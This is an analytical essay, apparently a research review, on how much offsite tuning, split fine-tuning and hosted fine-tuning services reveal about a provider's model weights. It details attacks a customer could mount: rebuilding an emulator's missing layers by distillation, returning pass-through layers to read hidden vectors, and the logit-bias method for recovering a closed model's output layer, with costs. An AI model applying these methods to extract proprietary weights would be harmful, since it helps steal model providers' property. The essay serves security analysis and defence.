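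The gap also depends heavily on the task. For EVA, a vision model with about a billion parameters, the tuned emulator classified 99.52% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 99.63% for the plug-in model. As with SciQ, the customer would have little reason to return the layers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such tasks are too easy to separate large models from small ones, and they expect larger gaps on harder tasks. They may be right, but then the same emulator can pass the privacy test on one dataset and fail it on another, even though the provider disclosed the same thing in both cases.

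Even the OPT-6.7B emulator was useful for some things. After tuning on WikiText, its perplexity was 13.48, better than the full model's 24.24 before tuning but worse than the plug-in model's 10.78.

The performance test also influenced the choice of compression method. Xiao and colleagues tried quantization, which stores each weight with less precision, and pruning, which removes individual weights. Both left little performance gap between the emulator and the plug-in model, so they preferred dropping layers. A quantized emulator would contain an approximation of every weight, while the one they chose contains exact copies of many weights and nothing of the others. It isn't obvious which is safer, and the performance test doesn't measure that.

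### Replacing the less important layers

Some layers matter much more than others, but dropping layers at even spacing doesn't account for this. *ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) estimates how important each layer is and replaces the less important ones with harmonizers, which are narrow feed-forward networks that roughly connect the layers on either side.

The method learns the importance scores by trial and error:

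1. It divides the model's layers into four groups and temporarily replaces half of each group with harmonizers. Layers with higher scores are more likely to stay.
2. It trains the harmonizers in this reduced model to predict ordinary text.
3. It samples three reduced models and measures the loss *L* of each on separate text. The reward for a model is *e*^(−*L*) minus the average of that quantity over the three.
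4. It raises the scores of the layers that were kept in a model with a positive reward, and lowers them if the reward was negative.

For example, if the three losses are 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6, the values of *e*^(−*L*) are 0.135, 0.100 and 0.074, with an average of 0.103. The first model's layers get a reward of 0.032, and the third model's get −0.029.

The provider chooses the highest-scoring layers in each group as the trainable layers, so the customer receives exact copies of the layers the method rates as most important. By default, the provider replaces a quarter of all the layers with harmonizers.

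To improve privacy, Yao and colleagues also compress the attention matrices in the layers that are neither trainable nor replaced. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components, ordered from largest to smallest. The emulator keeps only the largest components. For example, if a matrix has two components with sizes 5 and 1, keeping only the larger one preserves it exactly and loses the other. The default setting removes about 80% of the components.

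The feed-forward weights in these layers stay as they were, because compressing them made the plug-in model much worse. In GPT2-XL and the OPT models, they make up about two thirds of each layer. For GPT2-XL, the default settings give 4 trainable layers, 12 harmonizers and 32 layers with compressed attention. The share of the original layers' weights that the customer receives exactly is therefore

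(4 + 32 × 2/3) / 48 ≈ 53%.

Without the compression step, the provider would disclose 36 of the 48 layers, or 75%. Dropping layers evenly and keeping 16 in the middle would disclose 20 layers, or 42%, if the provider skipped distillation. These percentages come from the paper's settings and exclude the embedding tables.

Yao and colleagues use "privacy" to mean the difference in performance between the tuned emulator and the plug-in model. Averaged over eight question-answering benchmarks, the tuned GPT2-XL emulator scored 48.5% and the plug-in model 50.1% without the compression step, a gap of 1.6 points. With compression, they scored 45.0% and 49.3%, a gap of 4.3 points. Compression also removed some information about the attention weights, but Yao and colleagues didn't attack the emulator or measure how hard that information would be to recover.

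### Thinning out every layer

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on ScaleOT, take a different approach in *GradOT*. Their method needs no training and usually keeps every layer. They try to balance the emulator's two requirements, useful gradients and poor performance.

They score each possible change *δ* to a weight matrix *w* as

score = ‖(∂²ℓ/∂*w*²) *δ*‖₁ − λ (∂ℓ/∂*w*) · *δ*

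where ℓ is the model's loss. The first term estimates how much the change would disturb the gradient, and the second estimates how much it would raise the loss. A lower score is better, and λ sets the importance of raising the loss.

Suppose increasing one weight by 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.2 and change the gradient by 0.05. With λ = 1, the score is 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15. For another weight, the same increase might raise the loss by 0.01 and change the gradient by 0.3, which gives a score of 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29. The method favors altering the first weight, which has the lower score, because this damages the emulator's predictions and barely affects what the customer's layers learn.

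In attention, GradOT uses the score to select which components of each matrix to keep. ScaleOT also keeps selected components, but GradOT doesn't always choose the largest. In the feed-forward blocks, GradOT uses the score to remove some of the hidden neurons. The remaining neurons keep their original incoming and outgoing weights, so the customer receives exact slices of the provider's matrices. The customer doesn't need the neurons' original order, which it might not know.

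For OPT-1.3B, GradOT keeps 70% of the hidden neurons in each of the 20 middle layers. With the four trainable layers included, the customer receives about

(4 + 20 × 2/3 × 0.7) / 24 ≈ 56%

of the layers' weights exactly, along with compressed versions of the attention matrices. For OPT-6.7B, which keeps 80% of the neurons, the same calculation gives 59%.

Yao and colleagues define privacy as the difference in loss between the emulator and the full model, but they report differences in accuracy. On OPT-6.7B, the tuned emulator averaged 50.2% over eight benchmarks and the plug-in model 55.4%. The full model averaged 48.4% before tuning, so the customer's tuned emulator, which was meant to be weaker, did slightly better on these tasks than the provider's original model. The same happened with LLaMA-7B, where the tuned emulator averaged 52.1% and the untuned original 49.8%.

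One of their experiments shows that this measure is only loosely related to disclosure. They varied λ for the attention matrices of OPT-1.3B and tested the results on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. As λ rose from 0 to 100,000, the gap between the tuned emulator and the plug-in model grew from 2.4 points to 4.2. The emulator kept the same number of components throughout, and only the selection changed. By the paper's measure, privacy improved considerably, although the customer received just as many numbers from the provider's model. Yao and colleagues didn't test whether some sets of components are more useful to an attacker than others, and they didn't attack the emulator in any other way.

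### The gap compared with the weights disclosed

All of these methods have results for OPT-1.3B on the same eight benchmarks. The last column below gives the share of the weights in the model's 24 layers that the customer receives unchanged. The figure for CRaSh assumes that its emulator keeps as many layers as the version with evenly spaced layers it was compared with.

| Emulator | Tuned emulator, average | Plug-in model, average | Gap | Exact weights |
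|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing, no distillation | 43.2% | 46.5% | 3.3 | 50% |
| Even spacing, distilled | 46.6% | 49.0% | 2.4 | 17% |
| CRaSh | 43.6% | 48.4% | 4.8 | 50% |
| ScaleOT, no attention compression | 47.1% | 50.3% | 3.2 | 75% |
| ScaleOT | 46.2% | 49.9% | 3.7 | About 56% |
| GradOT | 45.0% | 49.8% | 4.8 | About 56% |

A provider can't use the gap to rank emulators by how much they disclose, although a larger gap is usually taken to mean more privacy. The distilled emulator has the smallest gap but discloses by far the fewest exact weights, at 17%, while CRaSh and GradOT have the largest gaps and disclose half or more. The 17% is a minimum, since the distilled emulator's other layers may still resemble the originals.

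The most useful emulator in the table also discloses the most. ScaleOT without attention compression produced the best plug-in model, which scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning of the full model (49.9% on average). However, *FedProxy* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that offsite tuning consistently performed worse than fine-tuning the full model centrally. Providers that want to close this gap have a reason to make their emulators more faithful, and an easy way to do that is to send more of the original weights.

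### Raising the loss on purpose

A newer method tries to make the emulator perform badly without making it less useful for training. Zhong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLEOT*, distinguish parameter privacy, which concerns the weights, from capability privacy, which concerns what the emulator can do. They argue that earlier emulators keep too much of the original model's ability, which customers could misuse.

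Their solution is to keep a fixed margin between the emulator's loss and the original's. If the emulator's loss were always exactly *c* higher, then for any setting *A* of the trainable layers

*L*_emulator(*A*) = *L*_original(*A*) + *c*.

If the emulator's loss exceeded the full model's by a constant *c*, both models would give the trainable layers identical gradients, because the gradient of a constant is zero. But perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the emulator's perplexity would be *e^c* times the full model's. If *c* were 2, a perplexity of 12 would become about 89.

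Zhong and colleagues report that the layers tuned this way work well in the original model and that the method reduces misuse of the emulator. Their theoretical results cover the rise in perplexity and the match between gradients, but they don't bound what a customer could learn about the weights.

A fixed loss margin and matching gradients aren't enough to keep a model secret, as a deliberately bad design shows. Suppose the original model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The provider adds a meaningless extra word to the vocabulary and has the emulator give it a probability of about 0.865, which shrinks the other three to 0.081, 0.041 and 0.014. The loss on any real word rises by exactly 2, and the gradients don't change. But a customer who ignores the extra word and rescales the other probabilities gets the original model back. LLEOT may be much harder to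 undo than this design.

LLEOT does address a real problem, because a customer can't use a sufficiently bad emulator in place of the provider's product. How long that protection lasts depends partly on how much it would cost a customer to train the emulator back towards the full model, which the next section covers.

### Attacks on emulators

Xiao and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they hadn't fully shown their method prevents leaks. They wrote that ["Future research should investigate the possibility of reconstructing the full model"] from the emulator and the trainable layers. The ScaleOT and GradOT papers address how to build better emulators but not reconstruction. The LLEOT abstract describes protection against misuse but doesn't mention a reconstruction attack.

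*VeilTune* (2026) tests customer-side attacks on three private fine-tuning methods other than offsite tuning, including Shen and colleagues' SAP. In these attacks, the provider's secret is a small adapter on top of a public model. The customer records the activations or logits it receives for its own data, then trains an adapter of the same shape to reproduce them. *VeilTune* reports that these values are enough to copy the provider's adapter. The attack wouldn't carry over directly to offsite tuning, because the customer runs the emulator on its own machines and receives no outputs during training from the layers the provider keeps hidden.

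A customer who has only an undistilled emulator can't calculate the missing layers, because the 22 layers it holds don't determine the exact weights of the other ten. This is a real advantage of offsite tuning over split fine-tuning. To recover the missing weights, the customer would need more information about the full model, such as its answers to queries after the provider puts the tuned layers back. But because the customer already has most of the model, it would start with far fewer unknown weights than a split fine-tuning customer who holds only the first and last few layers.

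## Does an emulator make it cheaper to distil the full model?

Starting from an emulator instead of random weights probably reduces the training needed to copy the full model, but a good open model may be just as useful a starting point. No published experiment appears to have made either comparison for offsite tuning. The nearest evidence comes from research on pruning, in which engineers remove parts of a language model and retrain what is left. In one study, starting from the remaining layers instead of random weights saved very roughly two thirds of the training.

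### How the attack would work

The attack begins after an ordinary offsite-tuning job, once the provider lets the customer query the finished model. The customer still has the emulator, so it can try to rebuild the rest:

1. It adds new layers to the emulator wherever the provider left some out (ten in OPT-6.7B).
2. It sets the final matrices of each new layer to zero. Because of the residual connections, these layers change nothing at first, and the rebuilt model starts out exactly as good as the emulator.
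3. It sends prompts to the full model and records the answers.
4. It trains the rebuilt model to give the same answers, updating either every layer or only the new ones.

If this works, the customer could also get a copy of the base model by replacing its fine-tuned layers with the originals, which it still has from the provider.

*TransLinkGuard* (2024) describes the closest published design, an attack on models whose weights are partly exposed on customers' devices. Like Huang and colleagues' FT-all attack, it copies the exposed weights into a surrogate and then trains all of the surrogate's parameters.

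Unlike a device owner, the customer also chooses what to send back, so it could return final layers that pass their input through unchanged. The full model's logits would then depend on the hidden middle section's output only through a normalization step and a matrix the customer already holds. OPT-6.7B produces about 50,000 logits from a vector of 4,096 numbers, so a customer who saw all the logits could solve for that vector, apart from its average and overall scale. It could then train directly on the hidden section's outputs. This follows from the design of offsite tuning, but nobody seems to have tried it. It wouldn't work on a service that returns only text, and a provider that tested the returned layers would probably notice something was wrong.

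### What offsite-tuning experiments show

In federated versions of offsite tuning, several customers tune the same layers and the provider merges their results. Papers on these versions, like those on the emulator designs described earlier, don't report any attack that queries the full model. *FedBiOT* (2024) distils its emulator, much as Xiao and colleagues did, until its internal representations differ only slightly from those of the section it replaces. The provider has therefore already done part of the distillation that an attacker would otherwise have to do.

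Xiao and colleagues' own distillation gives some idea of how far that work can go. They trained on roughly 10 billion tokens from the Pile, without adding any layers to the emulator. This closed the WikiText perplexity gap between the tuned emulator and a fully fine-tuned model by about half for OPT-1.3B and about three quarters for GPT2-XL. However, they could compare the emulator with the real middle section's activations, whereas a customer would normally see only the final answers.

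*FedProxy* shows what customers can do without any queries. The provider sends customers a stand-in made of half the model's layers, and they fine-tune all of it using LoRA. The table gives average accuracy on four question-answering datasets and on four language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark.

| | LLaMA2-7B, questions | LLaMA2-7B, GLUE | Mistral-7B, questions | Mistral-7B, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
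| Full model, untuned | 46.0% | 54.9% | 60.2% | 72.9% |
| Stand-in, untuned | 22.4% | 52.1% | 25.1% | 44.2% |
| Stand-in, tuned | 42.6% | 86.0% | 47.1% | 85.6% |
| Full model with tuned layers | 59.4% | 80.4% | 66.9% | 84.5% |

*FedProxy* cites the untuned stand-in's low scores as evidence that it protects the provider. But customers end up with the tuned stand-in, which beat the provider's finished model on GLUE, so a customer with that kind of task already has what it needs. The stand-in was much worse at answering questions, so a customer who wanted the model's wider knowledge would still have a reason to attack.

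### How much retraining brings back

A short training run can repair a lot of damage when few layers are missing. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed layers from four small models and measured six abilities. In a method that resembles the attack, they trained the pruned models on answers written by the intact ones, using at most 1,000 examples for each of six kinds of task.

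Removing two of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers cut its score for calling software functions to zero, its maths score to 7% of the original and its score for following instructions to 43%. Averaged over all six abilities, it kept about 35% of the original's scores. Training on 1 million tokens raised that to 83%. Meta trained the original on trillions of tokens, so this training used less than a millionth as much data.

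That result probably overstates how well the attack would work. Dhoka and colleagues chose training tasks to match their tests, and they note that the recovery applies to those tests. They also removed only an eighth of the layers, while the OPT-6.7B emulator lacks almost a third. Maths performance recovered slowly. On three of the four models, training for 4.48 million tokens restored significantly more of it than the planned 1-million-token runs did.

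On three models, small LoRA updates to every layer recovered 5 to 18 percentage points more of the original's scores than full training of the last three layers. An honest offsite-tuning customer changes only a few layers at the ends, so the tuned emulator's score may understate what a dishonest customer could get by training the whole emulator.

Much longer training doesn't necessarily restore the full model's performance when half the layers are gone. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined a public model whose developers removed a continuous block of 16 layers from Llama-3.1-8B, then distilled the full model into the remaining layers. The distillation used about 94 billion tokens, around 0.6% of the roughly 15 trillion Meta used to train the original. Even after further fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the smaller model didn't regain the original's reasoning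 performance. It still had only half the original's layers, though. An attacker who put new layers in the gap would have more capacity to recover the lost ability, but none of these studies tried that.

### A worked example with half of Llama

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared inherited layers with random weights as starting points for training a smaller model. They trained their own model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed 16 of its 32 layers, and retrained the remaining 4.5-billion-parameter model on 50 billion new tokens. They also trained the same half-depth architecture from random weights, once on those 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion.

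By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the 8-billion-parameter parent needed about 9.6 × 10²¹ operations. Based on Xu and colleagues' figures, the half-depth model needs 53% as much computation per token. The table combines these estimates. Accuracy is the average over eight benchmarks.

| Starting point | Training tokens | Operations | Share of parent's training computation | WikiText-2 perplexity | Accuracy |
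|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of the parent's layers | 50 billion | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 13% | 9.41 | 64.4% |
| Random weights | 50 billion | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 13% | 10.77 | 60.7% |
| Random weights | 250 billion | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 67% | 9.01 | 66.2% |

Starting from the inherited layers gave 3.7 percentage points more accuracy than a random start with the same amount of training. To match that result, the random start would have needed between 50 and 250 billion tokens. If accuracy and perplexity improve steadily each time the number of tokens doubles, it would have needed about 150 to 170 billion, or three times the training. This estimate is rough because I interpolated between two points. A single H100 (a common data-centre processor) running at 40% of its peak speed would take a little over five weeks to do the shorter run.

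Xu and colleagues point out that a developer also has to train the parent, and that once this training is counted, a randomly initialised model trained on all 250 billion tokens does better. This doesn't matter to a thief, because the provider has already trained the parent.

The retraining also used ordinary text, with no answers from the parent, so a provider can't prevent this kind of repair by limiting queries. Query limits would matter more if the attacker relied on answers alone, because collecting 50 billion tokens in answers of 500 tokens each would take 100 million queries, which would be hard to pass off as normal use. A more practical attack might do most of the repair on public text and save queries for the behaviour that public text can't supply. Xu and colleagues didn't test distillation, but they note that it could improve the results for models with whole parts removed.

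The head start over random weights shrinks as the provider withholds more layers, and it had almost disappeared when only two of the 32 layers were left. Most of the emulators described earlier keep between 40% and 75% of the layers, so they should give a useful head start.

### Some emulators help more than others

The head start was larger when the pruned model kept part of every layer. The table below compares different ways of removing about half of the parent's parameters, again by average accuracy.

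| What remains of the parent | Inherited weights, 50 billion tokens | Random weights, 50 billion | Random weights, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 complete layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Every layer, with fewer attention heads and feed-forward neurons | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Every layer, with half the individual weights | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

Thinning the layers gave a head start of 8.8 points, more than twice as much as dropping layers, and beat a random start given five times as much training. GradOT, the emulator by Yao and colleagues, removes some neurons and compresses attention in each layer, so it is the emulator most like the thinned model. It may therefore help an attacker more than an emulator with whole layers missing, although it scored well on the usual privacy test.

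Providers can also make an emulator worse on purpose, but ordinary tuning undoes much of the damage. When Yao and colleagues compressed the attention matrices in ScaleOT's emulator for OPT-1.3B, its average score was 8.6 points below the uncompressed version's before tuning and only 0.9 points below after. For GPT2-XL, the gap shrank from 9.7 points to 3.5. The emulator had just trained on the tasks used for these scores, so its more general abilities may not have recovered as well. The fixed loss margin in LLEOT might make an emulator harder to repair, but Zhong and colleagues' theoretical results don't establish how it would respond to an attacker who retrains every layer.

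An emulator's quality before repair can also be a poor guide to its quality afterwards. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested about 53,000 pruned models with and without a simple repair that replaces the missing layers with a linear map. The best layers to remove were spread out without the repair but formed one continuous block with it. Methods that ignored the repair when choosing layers missed the best repaired result by up to 189%. A provider that picks the emulator with the worst initial performance could therefore pick one that is easy to fix. The customer couldn't fit such a map in the usual way, which requires the full model's activations from both sides of the gap, but could train one on the full model's answers instead. For OPT-6.7B, the map would have about 17 million weights, compared with 200 million for a full layer.

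### Would an open model be a better start?

None of these studies compares an emulator with an open model as a starting point for distillation. But results for the OPT models show that an open model can be a strong alternative. OPT-1.3B has less than a third as many parameters as the 22-layer emulator that Xiao and colleagues made from OPT-6.7B. The table gives average accuracy on the same eight benchmarks.

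| Model in the customer's hands | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues' emulator of OPT-6.7B | 28.5% | 35.6% |
| GradOT's emulator of OPT-6.7B | 40.2% | 50.2% |
| OPT-1.3B, complete | 42.5% | 49.9% |

The small complete model, OPT-1.3B, beat the first emulator by 14 points both before and after tuning, and roughly matched GradOT's emulator. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the experimenters tuned every layer of OPT-1.3B but only four of each emulator's. An emulator with a low starting score might also improve quickly, since it may contain useful information that it can't use without its missing layers. Still, a customer who wanted a capable model and could download a good one of the same size would have little reason to start with a damaged emulator.

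In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a randomly initialised model that trained for longer overtook the one that started with inherited layers, which supports the same conclusion. An open model is in effect a randomly initialised model that someone else has already trained, often on trillions of tokens. The emulator's advantage would have to come from whatever the provider's secret model can do that open models can't. If the secret model is only slightly better than the open ones, that advantage is small.

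The emulator also has the advantage of coming with the provider's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the provider returns a probability for each possible token, a customer with the same tokenizer can compare each one with its own model's probability for that token. An open model from another family usually splits text differently, so the two sets of probabilities don't match one to one. Sharing a tokenizer matters less if the provider returns only text.

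The emulator's layers also already work with the provider's internal representations, so a copy built around them might have higher fidelity than an equally accurate copy built from an open model. This is a guess, because the pruning studies don't report fidelity.

Running and training a very large model is expensive from either starting point. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an emulator of a GPT-3-sized model would still be huge with a third of the middle layers. A thief with limited hardware might prefer a smaller open model and accept an imperfect copy.

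### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test the attack on any model whose full weights they hold, as long as it is clearly better than the open model they compare against. Otherwise, the open model would win before the attack began. They would make an emulator, tune it, return the layers and query the finished model as a customer would. Then they would train four students on the same answers, with the same amount of computation:

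- the emulator with new layers in the gaps
- the emulator as the provider sent it
- a network with random weights
- an open model of similar size from a different family

A fifth run should train the rebuilt emulator on public text alone, to separate what the queries contribute from what the emulator already contains. The researchers would need to repeat the runs with different numbers of queries, and with text-only answers as well as logits. They should measure fidelity as well as accuracy, and test written answers on subjects unrelated to the customer's task.

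The most useful result would be how much distillation each starting point needs to reach a given level of fidelity. Running the test on evenly spaced, GradOT and LLEOT emulators would also show whether the designs that perform worst when first received need the most distillation.

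## What do hosted fine-tuning services reveal about the weights?

Hosted fine-tuning services for closed models reveal far less than split fine-tuning or offsite tuning, and no published attack has recovered a closed model's weights through one. The closest attack, in 2024, recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20 through the ordinary query interface, which fine-tuning customers also have. It relied on token probabilities that providers have since restricted, and it doesn't recover earlier layers.

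### What the services return in late 2026

OpenAI and Google let customers query their fine-tuned models but don't give them the weights. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the service creates a checkpoint after every epoch and keeps the last three, which the customer can query like the finished model. In the guide's example, a checkpoint comes with a validation loss of 0.134 and a token accuracy of 0.874. Google Cloud gives each checkpoint of a tuned Gemini model its own endpoint.

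Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the reference page for its tuning interface, lists a setting for the storage directory where the service writes a job's output files. Customers can use this setting only if the base model is open.

| Service | Base models | Finished model | Checkpoints | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | A name to query | Last three epochs, to query | Loss and token accuracy |
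| Google, Gemini | Closed | An endpoint to query | Endpoints to query | Tuning and validation metrics |
| Tinker | Open | A downloadable adapter | Saved states that the customer can reload | Loss and log-probabilities for each batch |

The customer can also learn something from the tuned model's answers, especially if they come with log-probabilities (the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token). Access to these depends on the model. On OpenAI's developer forum, a post in the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* shows a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano. Customers could fine-tune that model, but OpenAI scheduled it for shutdown on October 23, 2026. For newer models, another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

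Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) wrote in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. Providers have good reason to restrict access to log-probabilities, because a complete set of logits reveals the model's last layer.

### Why logits reveal the last layer

A language model's final step multiplies a vector of *h* numbers, the hidden vector, by a matrix *W* with *l* rows and *h* columns. This produces one logit for each of the *l* tokens in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers.

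Carlini and colleagues exploited this difference in size. Each answer contains *l* logits computed from only *h* numbers, so the answers all lie in a subspace with at most *h* dimensions, however many prompts the attacker sends.

For example, suppose a model has four tokens and a width of 2, and three prompts produce the hidden vectors (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 0), which the attacker can't see.

| Token | Its row of *W* (secret) | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
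|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| D | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The logits for prompt 3 equal twice those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2. Any further prompt would also give a linear combination of the first two columns, so the attacker can conclude that the model's width is 2.

With thousands of prompts, the attacker finds the width using singular value decomposition, which ScaleOT also uses to compress attention matrices. The size of each component is called its singular value. In this example, the singular values are about 14.2, 3.5 and 0, and the two nonzero values correspond to the two dimensions. In a real model, rounding errors turn the zeros into tiny numbers, so the attacker looks for the point where the values drop sharply.

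The attacker needs slightly more prompts than the model has dimensions. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models, and for five of them the measured width was off by at most one. They measured 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 65B. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, but the attack measured 757 because the model barely uses some of its dimensions. Storing the weights of LLaMA 7B with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 made no meaningful difference to the attack.

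### Recovering the matrix

The same logits also reveal *W*, apart from one unknown. In the example, the attacker can take the columns for prompts 1 and 2 as a stolen matrix, with rows (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0). This equals *W* multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix *G* with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2):

stolen matrix = *W* · *G*

The attacker doesn't know *G*, because its columns are the two hidden vectors. For a real model, Carlini and colleagues build the stolen matrix from the largest components of the decomposition, which is more accurate than using raw columns. This matrix still differs from *W* by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

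They measured the stolen matrix's accuracy by finding the *G* that best aligned it with the real one. The remaining error on the open models was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for random weights. A thief couldn't do this alignment, because it requires the real matrix. But the thief could still use the stolen matrix as the last layer of a surrogate model and train the earlier layers to compensate for *G*.

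Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' attack on a private last layer works similarly, but Carlini and colleagues had no public encoder to supply the hidden vectors.

### From five probabilities to every logit

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned every logit. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users steer the model towards or away from certain words by adding a "logit bias" between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. A large enough bias pushed any token into the top five, so the interface returned its log-probability.

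A token's log-probability equals its logit minus a number that is the same for every token in that query. The attacker doesn't know this number, but it cancels out when one log-probability is subtracted from another. Suppose "the" is the most likely next token and the attacker adds a bias of 10 to the logit for "zebra". If the service then reports log-probabilities of −0.5 for "zebra" and −2.5 for "the", the biased logit for "zebra" is 2 higher than the logit for "the", so its original logit is 8 lower.

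Each query compares four tokens with the reference token, so the attacker can cover the vocabulary four tokens at a time. Finding the width takes fewer queries than finding the matrix, because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than *h* tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
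|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers recovered the full matrix only for ada and babbage, with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 after alignment. They did not recover the other three matrices because they wanted to protect the weights. The attack took up to 2 million queries for ada's width and up to 20 million for its matrix, nearly all of them very short.

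### About 2% of the model

LLaMA 7B's output matrix has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model's 6.7 billion parameters. For LLaMA 65B the share is about 0.4%, because the matrix grows more slowly than the rest of the model.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer. Its width may be more useful to a competitor than its weights, since width often correlates with a model's total size. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the width for the GPT-3.5 models. The logits also show which of two common kinds of normalization a model applies before its last layer, and the researchers confirmed this on ada and babbage.

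This leak is small compared with what customers are given in the other arrangements. A customer of a hosted service starts with none of the weights, while a customer in three-part split fine-tuning already holds the last layers, including the output matrix, and an offsite-tuning customer may hold more than half of the model's weights.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes the same leak, discovered independently at about the same time, but argues that its benefits outweigh the harm to providers. Customers can use the leak to check which model they are talking to and whether the provider has changed that model. The paper concludes that providers don't need to change their interfaces.

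### What providers changed

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns, so a user can no longer push a token into the top five and read its log-probability.

The attack still worked after this change, but it needed more queries. An attacker can raise one token's bias step by step until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one. Carlini and colleagues adjusted many tokens at once, which reduced the number of queries to 3.7 per logit without using any log-probabilities, compared with 0.25 for the original attack. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a similar search that OpenAI's interface still allowed. Removing the logit bias would be a stronger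 defence, but honest customers would lose the setting too.

OpenAI's reasoning models may be harder to attack, since they don't return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page also says that supported settings can vary by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. None of the five models that Carlini and colleagues attacked should still be in service. OpenAI had already deprecated ada and babbage, and it scheduled the other three for shutdown on September 28, 2026.

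Providers could also alter the logits to hide a model's width. Carlini and colleagues added fake dimensions to GPT-2 Small, which made its width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768 without materially changing its predictions. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) also proposes altering the logits for this purpose.

Plain random noise may not be enough for that. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added noise to the logits of a toy model of width 64. The attack still found the correct width when the noise was about as large as the logits. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, so noise protected the weights better than the width.

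### Narrowing down the unknown matrix

An attacker can learn more about *G* from the normalization step just before the last layer in most language models. Normalization gives every hidden vector the same length (apart from some scaling that the attacker can treat as part of *W*), so the vectors all lie on a sphere. Multiplying by *W* stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse. The attacker can fit an ellipsoid to the logits to work out how *W* stretches the hidden vectors, which leaves only a rotation unknown.

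If a provider rotated the hidden vectors throughout the model and adjusted the weights to match, every output would stay the same, so no one can determine the rotation from the outputs. This is another of the symmetries described at the start, and a copy with a different rotation would still work.

Fitting the ellipsoid is practical only for small models. For a model of width *h*, it takes about *h*²/2 answers, compared with about *h* for the basic attack. The computation grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width makes the fitting 64 times slower. Finlayson and colleagues fitted the ellipsoid accurately for a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64, then estimated the cost of collecting the answers for larger models at OpenAI's September 2025 prices.

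| Model | Width | Answers needed | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | About $1,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 at most (estimate) | 10.8 million | About $151,000 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | About $16.5 million |

The computation would be an even bigger obstacle. Finlayson and colleagues roughly extrapolated that it would take thousands of years on 64 processors for a 70-billion-parameter model. They think this difficulty could be useful, because a provider could prove that an output came from its model by showing that the logits lie on its secret ellipsoid. But the difficulty depends on current fitting methods, and they couldn't rule out a faster one.

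### Below the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the layers underneath are non-linear. Khilar argues that many of the weights in those layers can't be recovered from the output by any technique, because they never affect it.

Khilar's example is a feed-forward block with 64 inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The vectors that reach it vary in only 8 of the 64 dimensions. The weights for the other 56 dimensions receive no input, so changing them leaves every output the same. They make up 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the block's first matrix, or 87.5%.

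That figure comes from the choice of 8 dimensions, and a real model's layers may use many more. A thief who only wants a working copy doesn't need the weights that never affect the output. The example also doesn't show whether anyone could recover the remaining 256 weights, which do affect the output.

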